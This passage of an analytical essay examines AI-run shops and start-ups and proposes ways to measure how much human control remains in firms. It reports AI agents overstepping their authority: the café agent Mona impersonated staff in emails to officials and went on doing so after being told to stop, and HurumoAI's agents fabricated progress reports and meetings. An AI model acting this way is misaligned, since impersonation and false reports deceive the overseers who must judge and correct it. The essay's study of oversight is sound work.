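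Hanna Petersson, of Andon's technical staff, suspected the cause was Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Once the record of an order falls outside the window, the model acts as if it had never placed the order. Luna's lost attendance policy looks like the same kind of fault.

By mid-May the café had sold about $5,700 worth of coffee and food, and less than $5,000 of the budget remained. The company hoped most of the spending had been on setting up. The café was then drawing 50 to 80 curious customers a day, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. A barista there said the pay was good, but Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, lost track of his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself.

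Customers' early interest in the café did not last. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café logged fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many of those days, the fee for running the model equalled or exceeded the day's takings.

Mona's decision to stop ordering fresh food may explain much of the fall. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news report on a visit to the café that month, describes an almost empty food counter, where the only thing left to eat was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Mona had stopped the orders over the summer after finding that the café was throwing away unsold pastries. A barista, Rubel Ali, said office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left. A telephone on the wall, meant for comments to the manager, answered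 with the opening hours.

The decision got rid of the waste. This case closely fits Christiano's worry about software that pursues whatever people can measure, because the records included pastries thrown in the bin but not families who walked out. Ali could see the loss of customers every day, but he didn't place the orders.

### A start-up with one human, and a company for sale

In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded a startup, HurumoAI, and staffed it with AI agents he had built on a commercial platform. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes him as its chief executive alongside an AI co-chief called Kyle, with other agents in posts such as head of sales and marketing. The company's product was Sloth Surf, an app that procrastinates on the user's behalf.

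Ratliff's agents helped to build the app, but they also invented results. Newser's *Startup Founder Goes All-In on AI Workers, Chaos Ensues* (2025), a summary of his account for *Wired*, mentions fabricated progress reports and meetings that never took place. Futurism reports that the agents also began organising a staff outing in his absence and without his permission. The fabrications matter more than the outing because, at the last stage of the hotel chain, the directors judge the software's plan from the software's own report, and Ratliff had to rely on similar reports. He had built every agent himself and could go through their messages, while a director with forty hotels and a bought-in system would have neither advantage.

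Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up with Canadian founders, has the most ambitious plan. In July 2026 it said it would spend up to $1 million to buy an existing software company and show that its AI could run one (Hemmadi, 2026, *Skyfall AI wants to buy a small tech business*). Its chief executive, Sam Pasupalak, wants to build "a completely automated enterprise". Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* adds that Skyfall might buy an online shop instead, and that the founders first tested their AI on the computer game *RollerCoaster Tycoon*. According to NextView, an investor in Skyfall, people would sign the legal papers and set up the first systems, and after that almost no human would be involved. Skyfall doesn't appear to have announced a purchase since.

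The purchase would be the closest thing yet to a deliberate within-firm shift, since the company would already have customers and a way of working. Skyfall's proposed test is weak, though. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*, the AI should double the company's revenue within six months. A new owner can double a small firm's revenue by spending heavily on advertising and still lose money, and publicity about an AI chief executive would itself bring in customers.

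The same article describes two companies that claimed in 2022 to have an AI chief executive. NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese games company, gave the title to a program called Tang Yu at a subsidiary, and the spirits maker Dictador gave it to a robot called Mika. People still made the major decisions at both companies, so the title did not show who was running them.

### What people kept

The organisers of the trials divided the work as follows:

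| Trial | What the software decided | What people kept |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Stock, suppliers, prices, discounts | The premises, the choice of models and tools, the power to end it |
| Andon Market | Goods, prices, rotas, whom to hire | The lease, the employment contracts, part of the bills, review of the dismissal, monitoring and override |
| Andon Café | Menu, orders, hiring, pay | The employment contracts, a veto on bad pay, the budget, the choice of model |
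| HurumoAI | Much of the work on product, sales and marketing | The post of chief executive and control over every agent |
| Skyfall's purchase (planned) | Nearly all operations | The purchase, the legal papers, the first set-up |

In each case a person or a human-owned company holds the legal position, as it must where the law requires human directors. Andon Market's website described the shop as "AI-owned" and carried a message signed "Luna, Owner". Legally, the shop belongs to a company called Vendings and Stuff, which Andon Labs fully owns. The website therefore overstated the AI's position, unlike the hotel chain, which looks human-run but may not be.

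The organisers all had *the power to overrule*, one of the criteria for control, and Andon Labs used it. An automated guardrail compares Luna's conduct with its instructions and alerts the staff to breaches. The staff stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law. But this power was less complete in practice. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona emailed the alcohol licensing department under an Andon employee's name because it reasoned that officials would answer a person faster. After being told to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name. Andon could still have switched Mona off, but that is a much cruder form of control than giving an order that the AI follows.

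*The ability to judge* was strong at Anthropic and Andon Labs, whose staff understand the models and could see every purchase the one-room business made. Ratliff's ability was weaker because his agents made things up.

The shops do worst on *influence on outcomes*. Andon's staff could have restocked the pastry counter with one message, but they let bad business decisions stand because correcting every mistake would have made the trial pointless. The baristas talked Mona out of cooking the eggs, the kind of check that lower-level employees provide in ordinary firms. But they failed to persuade Mona about the pastries, and no colleague was there to check Mona's dealings with the licensing officials.

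People decided the *aims and options* in every trial, choosing the city, the kind of business and the goal of profit. At Andon Market they also made the largest single commitment, three years' rent totalling $270,000, which is nearly three times the budget they gave Luna. Andon Labs also had *the ability to withdraw*, since it could close either business without harming its main one, although it would still owe the rent.

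Ratliff made the decisions at HurumoAI, so it was plainly run by a person. At Project Vend and Andon Market, software made nearly all the everyday decisions, but people chose the site, funding and design, and Anthropic rebuilt the whole system between phases. People therefore controlled these shops through their design, as the partners at Renaissance control their firm, although this control was weaker in the first phase, when customers could set their own discounts. Andon Café comes closest to a business that people own but don't run. For months, Mona decided whether it sold food, against the judgement of the counter staff, a choice that may matter more than anything else about a café.

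Even the café may be responding to its owners' reasons, as the tracking test requires. According to PYMNTS, Andon Labs said that the café is not a commercial venture and exists to reveal how AI fails before such agents work without supervision. An empty food counter serves that purpose well.

### What the losses say about competition

An AI can make most of the decisions in a small business. Luna and Mona found suppliers, dealt with officials, hired people and kept their businesses open for months, which would have sounded far-fetched when Project Vend began. But the argument that competition pushes firms to hand over control also requires AI-run businesses to outperform those run by people.

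The evidence so far is thin, but it points against replacing shop managers with AI. In San Francisco, the AI cost about $4,000 a month, which equalled the shop's total sales and is roughly what an American shop manager earns.

The losses don't show that AI managers are worse than human ones, since nobody ran a comparable human-managed shop on the same street, and many new shops lose money in their first year. Publicity also distorted the sales. Luna wrote in a post thirteen days after the shop opened (Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*) that novelty brings people in once and quality has to bring them back, and the café's numbers support this.

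The businesses also survived for reasons unrelated to their customers. A café with less than $5,000 left in May and a handful of purchases a day in November would normally have closed. Andon Labs must have kept paying because it wanted the results, and perhaps the attention too, and competition can't select among firms whose owners are willing to lose money. In September it announced that it was opening up the platform behind these trials, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) notes, so it has something to sell whether or not the shops sell anything.

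Any judgment of how well AI runs these businesses will also go out of date quickly. Project Vend went from a loss under Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a reported profit under Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 within about six months. Luna had moved from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Fable 5 by July, and Andon's engineers later moved Mona from Gemini to a newer OpenAI model. The newer models still made errors. Fable 5 logged "no issue" when an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and the café's new model had not brought back the pastries by November. Mona's main fault in the spring was ordering too much, but by the autumn it was ordering almost nothing.

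Lukas Petersson is pleased that Luna is kind to its staff, but he also mentioned tests in which more ruthless models made more money, which may matter more in the long run. If that holds in real shops, competition would affect which model an owner picks as well as how closely she watches it. An owner who wanted a considerate manager would have to accept lower profits, just as the hotel family would to keep its long-serving housekeepers.

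A chain could run a much better trial than any of these. The hotel family might choose five of its forty hotels at random, let software manage them for two years, and compare them with the other thirty-five. It would have to count the cost of the AI, the supervisors' time and any money it put in to keep the five going. It would also need to record how often head office stepped in, because if a hotel does well with weekly corrections from a person, its results are evidence about the software and the person together.

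## What counts of human-owned firms leave out

Suppose the family's forty hotels are in Britain, and somebody tries to find out from public records who runs them. The company register names the directors and the "people with significant control", who are mostly those with more than a quarter of the shares or votes, or with the right to appoint most of the board. The list also covers anyone who exercises significant influence over the company in some other way, but only a person or an organisation with legal status can be on it. The accounts give sales, profit and the number of staff, and include the software among other costs. A reader comparing the chain's first stage with its last might notice only that it had fewer staff.

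Statistical offices rely largely on records of this kind to count firms, firm births and deaths, workers and sales. Even a simple count depends on a definition. In August 2026 the U.S. Small Business Administration proposed raising the size limits that define a small business. SBA (2026) put the number of American small businesses at 36 million and expected the new limits to add more than 110,000 by reclassifying existing firms.

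### What a yes to AI means

The official figures closest to the question measure AI use. Every two weeks the U.S. Census Bureau sends about 200,000 firms a questionnaire on business conditions, which includes a question on whether they have used AI in the past fortnight. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share at 17.3 per cent in November 2025 and 24.6 per cent in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026. Larger firms are more likely to use AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) gives 40.7 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8 per cent for those with 20 to 49, both averaged over six surveys.

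AI use grew slightly more than firms had expected. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20 and 23 per cent of businesses surveyed from December to early May expected to be using AI within six months.

Figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable with later ones. Until then, as the Federal Reserve (2026) explains, the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", so a hotel that used it only for advertising could fairly say no. The question now covers a firm's use of AI in "any of its business functions". The jump in adoption between the two series comes partly from the new wording.

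Firms that answer yes may be using AI in very different ways. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a longer set of questions that the Bureau added between November 2025 and February 2026. Of the businesses that used AI, 45 per cent used it for strategy and business development, the function closest to the hotel chain's yearly plan. But workers most often used generative AI for writing or editing, at 85 per cent. A firm could therefore report using AI for strategy whether AI wrote the plan or only corrected its spelling.

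The Bureau also asked whether AI replaced tasks or helped people do them, and 66 per cent of the firms using AI said that it only helped. This is the survey's closest question to who makes the decisions, but it doesn't measure that directly. A manager at a hotel chain who accepts every suggested price with one click would truthfully say that the software helps her with pricing. The chain could keep giving that answer long after its staff had lost real authority over prices.

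Measured AI use is also higher when firms are weighted by employment. According to the working-paper version of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18 per cent of firms used AI during the period of the extra questions, but those firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Only about one in ten of the businesses in the sample responded. The survey also excludes farms and businesses without employees, so a company with software in charge and no staff, of the kind BCG's article imagined, would not receive the questionnaire.

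The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has asked managers more directly about *algorithmic management*, meaning software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. More than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries took part in its survey, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), by the trade union body TUAC. A New Stardom blog post, *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work*, says 90 per cent of firms in the United States and 79 per cent in Europe use such software. These rates are high partly because the post counts shift-scheduling and task-tracking systems that many offices would regard as ordinary. The figures for each type of tool are much lower. The OECD reports that in Japan 32 per cent of managers worked for firms with software that monitored workers, 25 per cent for firms with software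 that gave instructions and 11 per cent for firms with software that evaluated workers.

A firm can provide a tool without its managers following it. The most useful answers in the OECD survey are about what managers thought of the tools. In *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), managers often said that the software improved their decisions, but they also complained that accountability was unclear and that they couldn't easily follow the software's logic. Someone who can't follow a tool's logic is less able to judge what it proposes. If the OECD had also asked how often those managers went against the tool, it could have begun to measure their real authority.

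The consultancy McKinsey surveys companies about AI agents, which are software that carries out a series of steps on its own. *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026), a summary by the software vendor Fullstory, reports that 40 per cent of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 per cent. "Scaling" refers to how widely a firm uses agents, not how important their decisions are. A company with a thousand agents sorting invoices would count, while a company with a single agent that wrote its budget might not.

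### A number that follows decisions

Economists who study productivity have long faced a similar problem. An industry can become more productive because its firms improve or because better firms replace worse ones, and you can't tell which from the total. *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2001) sets out a way to separate the two, and the same arithmetic can be applied to control with little change. Foster and Haltiwanger also co-wrote the Census paper on AI.

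Let *s* be a firm's share of all revenue, and let *h* be the share of its key decisions that people really make, in the sense of having real authority over them. Then

*H* = the sum of *s* × *h* over all firms

*H* is 1 if people make every key decision everywhere and 0 if they make none. Between two dates, its change splits exactly into five parts, where *H* stands for its value at the earlier date:

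- **Within surviving firms:** each firm's old revenue share times the change in its *h*.
- **Market share:** the change in each surviving firm's revenue share times the gap between its old *h* and *H*.
- **Both at once:** the change in each surviving firm's share times the change in its *h*.
- **Entry:** each new firm's revenue share times the gap between its *h* and *H*.
- **Exit:** minus each closed firm's old revenue share times the gap between its old *h* and *H*.

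Suppose people make 90 per cent of the key decisions in 100 firms of equal size, so *H* is 0.9. Over some years, five of the firms close, and five new firms of the same size, run entirely by software, replace them. The other 95 stay open, but people in them now make only 30 per cent of the key decisions, so *H* falls to 0.95 × 0.3, or 0.285.

The average has fallen by 0.615. Surviving firms account for 0.57 of the fall (0.95 × 0.6) and new firms for 0.045 (0.05 × 0.9). Closures contribute nothing, because the firms that closed were no different from the average. So 93 per cent of the fall happened inside firms that stayed in business. Someone who tracked closures would report that 95 per cent of human-run firms had survived, and someone who counted owners would find that people owned all 100.

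Two other invented cases start from the same 100 firms. In the first, no firm closes, but half the firms let people's share of decisions fall to 0.3 and take a quarter of the whole market from the other half. In the second, the 100 firms don't change, but 50 software-run businesses open, each with a hundredth of an ordinary firm's sales.

| | Survivors hand over decisions | Careful firms lose customers | Tiny AI-run firms open |
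|---|---|---|---|
| Original firms still open | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Firms run entirely by software | 5 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50 of 150 |
| Firms owned by people | All | All | All |
| *H* at the end | 0.285 | 0.450 | 0.896 |
| Fall within surviving firms | 0.570 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Fall because firms that handed over also grew | 0 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Fall from entry and exit | 0.045 | 0 | 0.004 |

In the last column, a third of all firms have no person in charge, yet people have lost almost nothing. Counting AI-run shops and start-ups could therefore overstate the change as much as counting surviving firms understates it.

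The second column shows the change that the argument about competition predicts, since careless firms grow at the expense of careful ones. Economists have found that market selection among ordinary manufacturers is slow, which is a reason to expect the change inside firms to be larger than the change from customers switching firms. Anyone with real figures for *h* could check this.

No statistical office collects *h*, so all of these numbers are invented, but the first result doesn't depend much on them. If 95 of the 100 firms survive and five software-run firms replace the rest, the survivors account for more than half of the fall once their own *h* drops below about 0.85, which would require people there to give up only one key decision in twenty.

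### Farms that their owners do not run

American chicken farming shows that people can own a small business but have little control over it, even with no AI involved. Most chickens Americans eat come from farmers, called growers, who work under contract to large companies called integrators. The grower owns the chicken houses, pays for the electricity and does the work. The integrator owns the hatchery, feed mill and processing plant. It delivers the chicks and feed, collects the grown birds five to nine weeks later and pays the grower a fee.

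Many growers borrowed to build their chicken houses under the SBA's main loan programme, in which the government guarantees part of a bank's loan to a small firm. Between 2012 and 2016 the agency guaranteed 1,535 loans to growers, worth about $1.8 billion. To decide whether a borrower was small, it was supposed to include the borrower's *affiliates*, the businesses that controlled it or that it controlled. A farm controlled by a billion-dollar chicken company would not qualify.

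The SBA Office of Inspector General concluded in its *Evaluation of SBA 7(a) Loans Made to Poultry Farmers* (2018) that the growers appeared to be affiliates of the integrators. Integrators told growers how to light, heat and ventilate the houses, when to inspect the flock and even which way to walk through the building. They could demand expensive new equipment that growers needed further loans to buy. A grower who disobeyed might get fewer chicks or none. According to an industry study cited in the report, 42 per cent of growers had contracts that promised nothing beyond the current flock.

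Growers' right to leave was also worth little, because chicken houses have few other uses and more than half of growers had only one or two integrators in their area. The inspector general looked at loans that had gone bad after a grower lost a contract. One farm appraised at $1.95 million sold for $135,000, and another appraised at $835,000 sold for $90,000.

The SBA had missed this because it relied on a 1993 decision, in which an official read one contract and found that its terms alone didn't take away the grower's independence. By 2018 the agency couldn't find that contract. Its staff also said they knew little about the poultry business. By 2016 banks were approving 69 per cent of these loans under authority the SBA had delegated to them.

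The report's evidence is thinner than its $1.8 billion headline figure suggests. The inspector general picked the sample by judgement, choosing loans of the median or largest size for a year. The National Chicken Council (2018), the industry's trade body, pointed out that the sample contained only eleven loans. The report itself says that the loans "may be ineligible". According to American Banker, opponents in Congress argued that most growers ran varied farms on which chickens brought in only part of the income. The finding would be much weaker for those farms. But at a House Small Business Committee (2018) hearing, a member said that the report confirmed what the committee had already suspected.

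In September 2018 the SBA proposed treating a firm as an affiliate of any customer that had provided more than 85 per cent of its revenue over three years. *Express Loan Programs; Affiliation Standards* (2020), the rule that followed, records 1,137 comments on this and related changes, only 56 of them in favour. Many commenters worried about chicken farmers. The agency softened the proposal to exempt firms that were free to sell elsewhere. Chicken contracts usually forbid growers to raise a competitor's birds, so the SBA also offered to examine individual contracts, looking at how either side could end them, who bore the risk, whether the small firm could profit from its own efforts, and why the restrictions were there.

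The rule took effect on 11 March 2020. Sixteen days later, Congress cancelled it in its emergency pandemic relief package, according to the SBA's *Express Loan Programs; Affiliation Standards; Rescission* (2020).

In 2023 the agency dropped its separate test of control. SBA (2023) argued that deciding who controls a business required expert knowledge of contracts and "judgement calls" that confused lenders and applicants and produced inconsistent results. It kept ownership, which it called the customary basis for deciding who controls a business. Its concern about the burden was reasonable, since it had estimated in 2020 that clearer guidance on affiliation alone would save two to four hours on each of 77,000 determinations a year. A trade group objected that ownership and control were both essential to knowing whether a small firm was independent. A bill in the 2023–24 Congress would have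 restored the control test for the main loan programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Administration (SBA) Business Loan Program Rule Changes*.

So a grower could be a suspected affiliate in 2018 and an independent business owner under the 2023 rules while working in the same houses under the same instructions. The agency changed its test because the old one was hard to apply, and nobody claimed that growers had gained any freedom.

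The comparison with the hotel chain has a large gap, because there may be nobody behind the chain's board making its decisions. People at the chicken company made the grower's decisions, so an official could find that the company was in control, as judges did in the tax cases. An agency that found it too much trouble to judge control when there was a contract, a controlling company and a farmer to interview is unlikely to take on a harder case by choice.

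### Asking who decides

People have measured control before, on a smaller scale. Berle and Means took the 200 largest American companies outside banking and sorted them by who could pick the board. They used five main types:

| Type of control | Share of companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly complete ownership | 6% | 4% |
| Majority of the shares | 5% | 2% |
| Large minority of the shares | 23% | 14% |
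| Legal device, such as a chain of holding companies | 21% | 22% |
| Management, with no large owner | 44% | 58% |

(Receivers ran the last 1 per cent.) With only 200 companies, a small team could look at each one. The result was rough, but it changed how economists thought about the modern firm. Berle and Means drew the line between minority and management control at about 20 per cent of the shares, with exceptions where they knew of them. This showed who could choose the directors, but not whether those directors read what they signed. The choice of weights also mattered here, since managers controlled less than half of the companies but well over half of the wealth.

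The World Management Survey, which grew out of Bloom and Van Reenen's scoring of manufacturers, comes closer to showing who makes decisions. *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (2012), which they wrote with Raffaella Sadun, used answers from almost 4,000 firms in the United States, Europe and Asia to measure how much a plant manager could decide without head office. Interviewers asked how much the manager could invest without permission, and who decided on hiring permanent workers, introducing new products, and sales and marketing. Firms with headquarters in regions where people trust one another more gave their plant managers more freedom.

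The method is as useful as the questions. The interviewers telephoned managers, asked open questions and scored the answers themselves. The managers didn't know they were being scored, and the interviewers didn't know how well the firm was doing. This removes some of the temptation to give a flattering answer, which would be strong for a director asked whether she rubber-stamps decisions.

The same approach could work for software, with at least one question for each criterion of control:

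| Criterion | Question | Answer that suggests software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Power to overrule | What is the largest order or price change the software can put through before a person approves it? | There is no limit, or nobody knows it |
| Ability to judge | What figures do you check its plan against? | Its own forecasts |
| Influence on outcomes | Tell me about the last proposal you rejected. What was wrong with it? | Nobody can remember one |
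| Aims and options | Who wrote the aims it works to, and when did anyone last change them? | The supplier, at installation |
| Ability to withdraw | If it stopped for a month, who would set prices and rotas? | Nobody here has done it |

Each of the five criteria misclassifies some firms when used alone, so no single answer would settle whether a firm is human-run. But if all five answers were worrying, the firm would be hard to describe as human-run.

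Interviews can mislead because people may not know how much they rely on the AI. The hotel manager may sincerely believe that she judges every price, even if she doesn't. The chicken inspectors didn't have this problem, because growers knew very well who was giving the orders. The interviewers would need to check some of the answers against behaviour, by persuading a random part of the sample to plant errors in the AI's recommendations or hide a few of them.

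A survey like this would need only about 1,100 randomly chosen firms to estimate the share that had lost control to within three percentage points, as long as the firms that took part were like those that refused. The Census Bureau collected about a hundred times as many responses, some 117,000, for its extra questions on AI. Because *H* gives more weight to bigger firms, a statistician would add the few hundred largest companies to the random sample. The Berle and Means approach of studying each company closely would suit this group. The largest firms are also the most likely to refuse, because a frank answer could be used against them in shareholder lawsuits.

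### What the ordinary counts get right

The hotel family might say that this misses what it cares about. It still gets the profits and could still sell the hotels, fire the supplier or change the aims. For questions about who gets the income from business, ordinary ownership statistics are the right measure and *H* would be useless. If software ran every firm well and people held all the shares, those people might be richer than ever.

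How much an owner's right to change course is worth depends on what the business would sell for without the company or software that runs it. Growers who owned their chicken houses had an income only while the integrator kept sending chicks, and the houses lost most of their value when it stopped. The growers still owed the debt and had little choice. Hotel owners are in a better position, because a hotel is worth a good deal to another operator whichever system sets its prices. For the chicken farms in the inspector general's report, the value without an integrator became known only at the final sale, because the appraisals made for the loans had assumed a contract with one. In principle, a valuer could estimate this value in advance for a company whose staff no longer know how to run it without its software.

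Figures on the use of AI probably also exaggerate, for now, how much firms have handed over to it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 per cent of their firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The short hours are weaker evidence than they seem, because a director who signs an AI's plan unread also spends little time using the software. The lack of effect that most executives reported is stronger evidence that firms have handed over little.

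Other surveys have found similar results. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on 2,473 people who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme for small businesses. Of their firms, 86 per cent used AI, and 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. The owners had all chosen to go on a business course, so their firms were not typical, and the trend is more interesting than the level. Among those using AI, the share using it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18 per cent in 2024 to 42 per cent in 2026, and about three quarters had no formal policy on how staff should use it. In Europe, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) found that most algorithmic management still assisted managers and did not fully automate their decisions.

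If these surveys are about right, *H* is still high in most industries, and the low figures in the worked example describe a possible future. That is a reason to start measuring now, because a statistician who began after *H* had fallen would have no earlier figure to compare with.

The hardest objection is that "key decisions" is a matter of opinion, so the same firm can have several values of *h* on the same day. At the hotel chain's third stage, software handles prices, rotas and purchasing, while people handle the yearly plan, loans, sites and senior appointments. Counted by type, people make four of the seven key decisions, so *h* is 0.57. Counted one by one, they make almost none, because the software sets hundreds of prices a day. Weighted by the money at stake, *h* is 0.7 if the three routine kinds of decision account for 30 per cent of it.

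The consumer price index has a similar problem. The choice of goods in its basket is partly arbitrary, but statisticians can tell whether prices have risen by keeping the basket fixed for a while. A fixed list of decisions would allow the same kind of comparison over time, which is roughly what Anthropic tries to provide for one firm with its index of its own research. But the price index weights goods by how much households spend on them, and no records show how much each decision matters to a company.

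Reporting each function separately would avoid some of the trouble, because readers could apply their own weights. For the overall figure, the owners' opinion of which functions matter most to their firm seems the best available guide. Surveyors would have to ask for it before the owners bought the software, since afterwards they would have some reason to play down the importance of the work it does.
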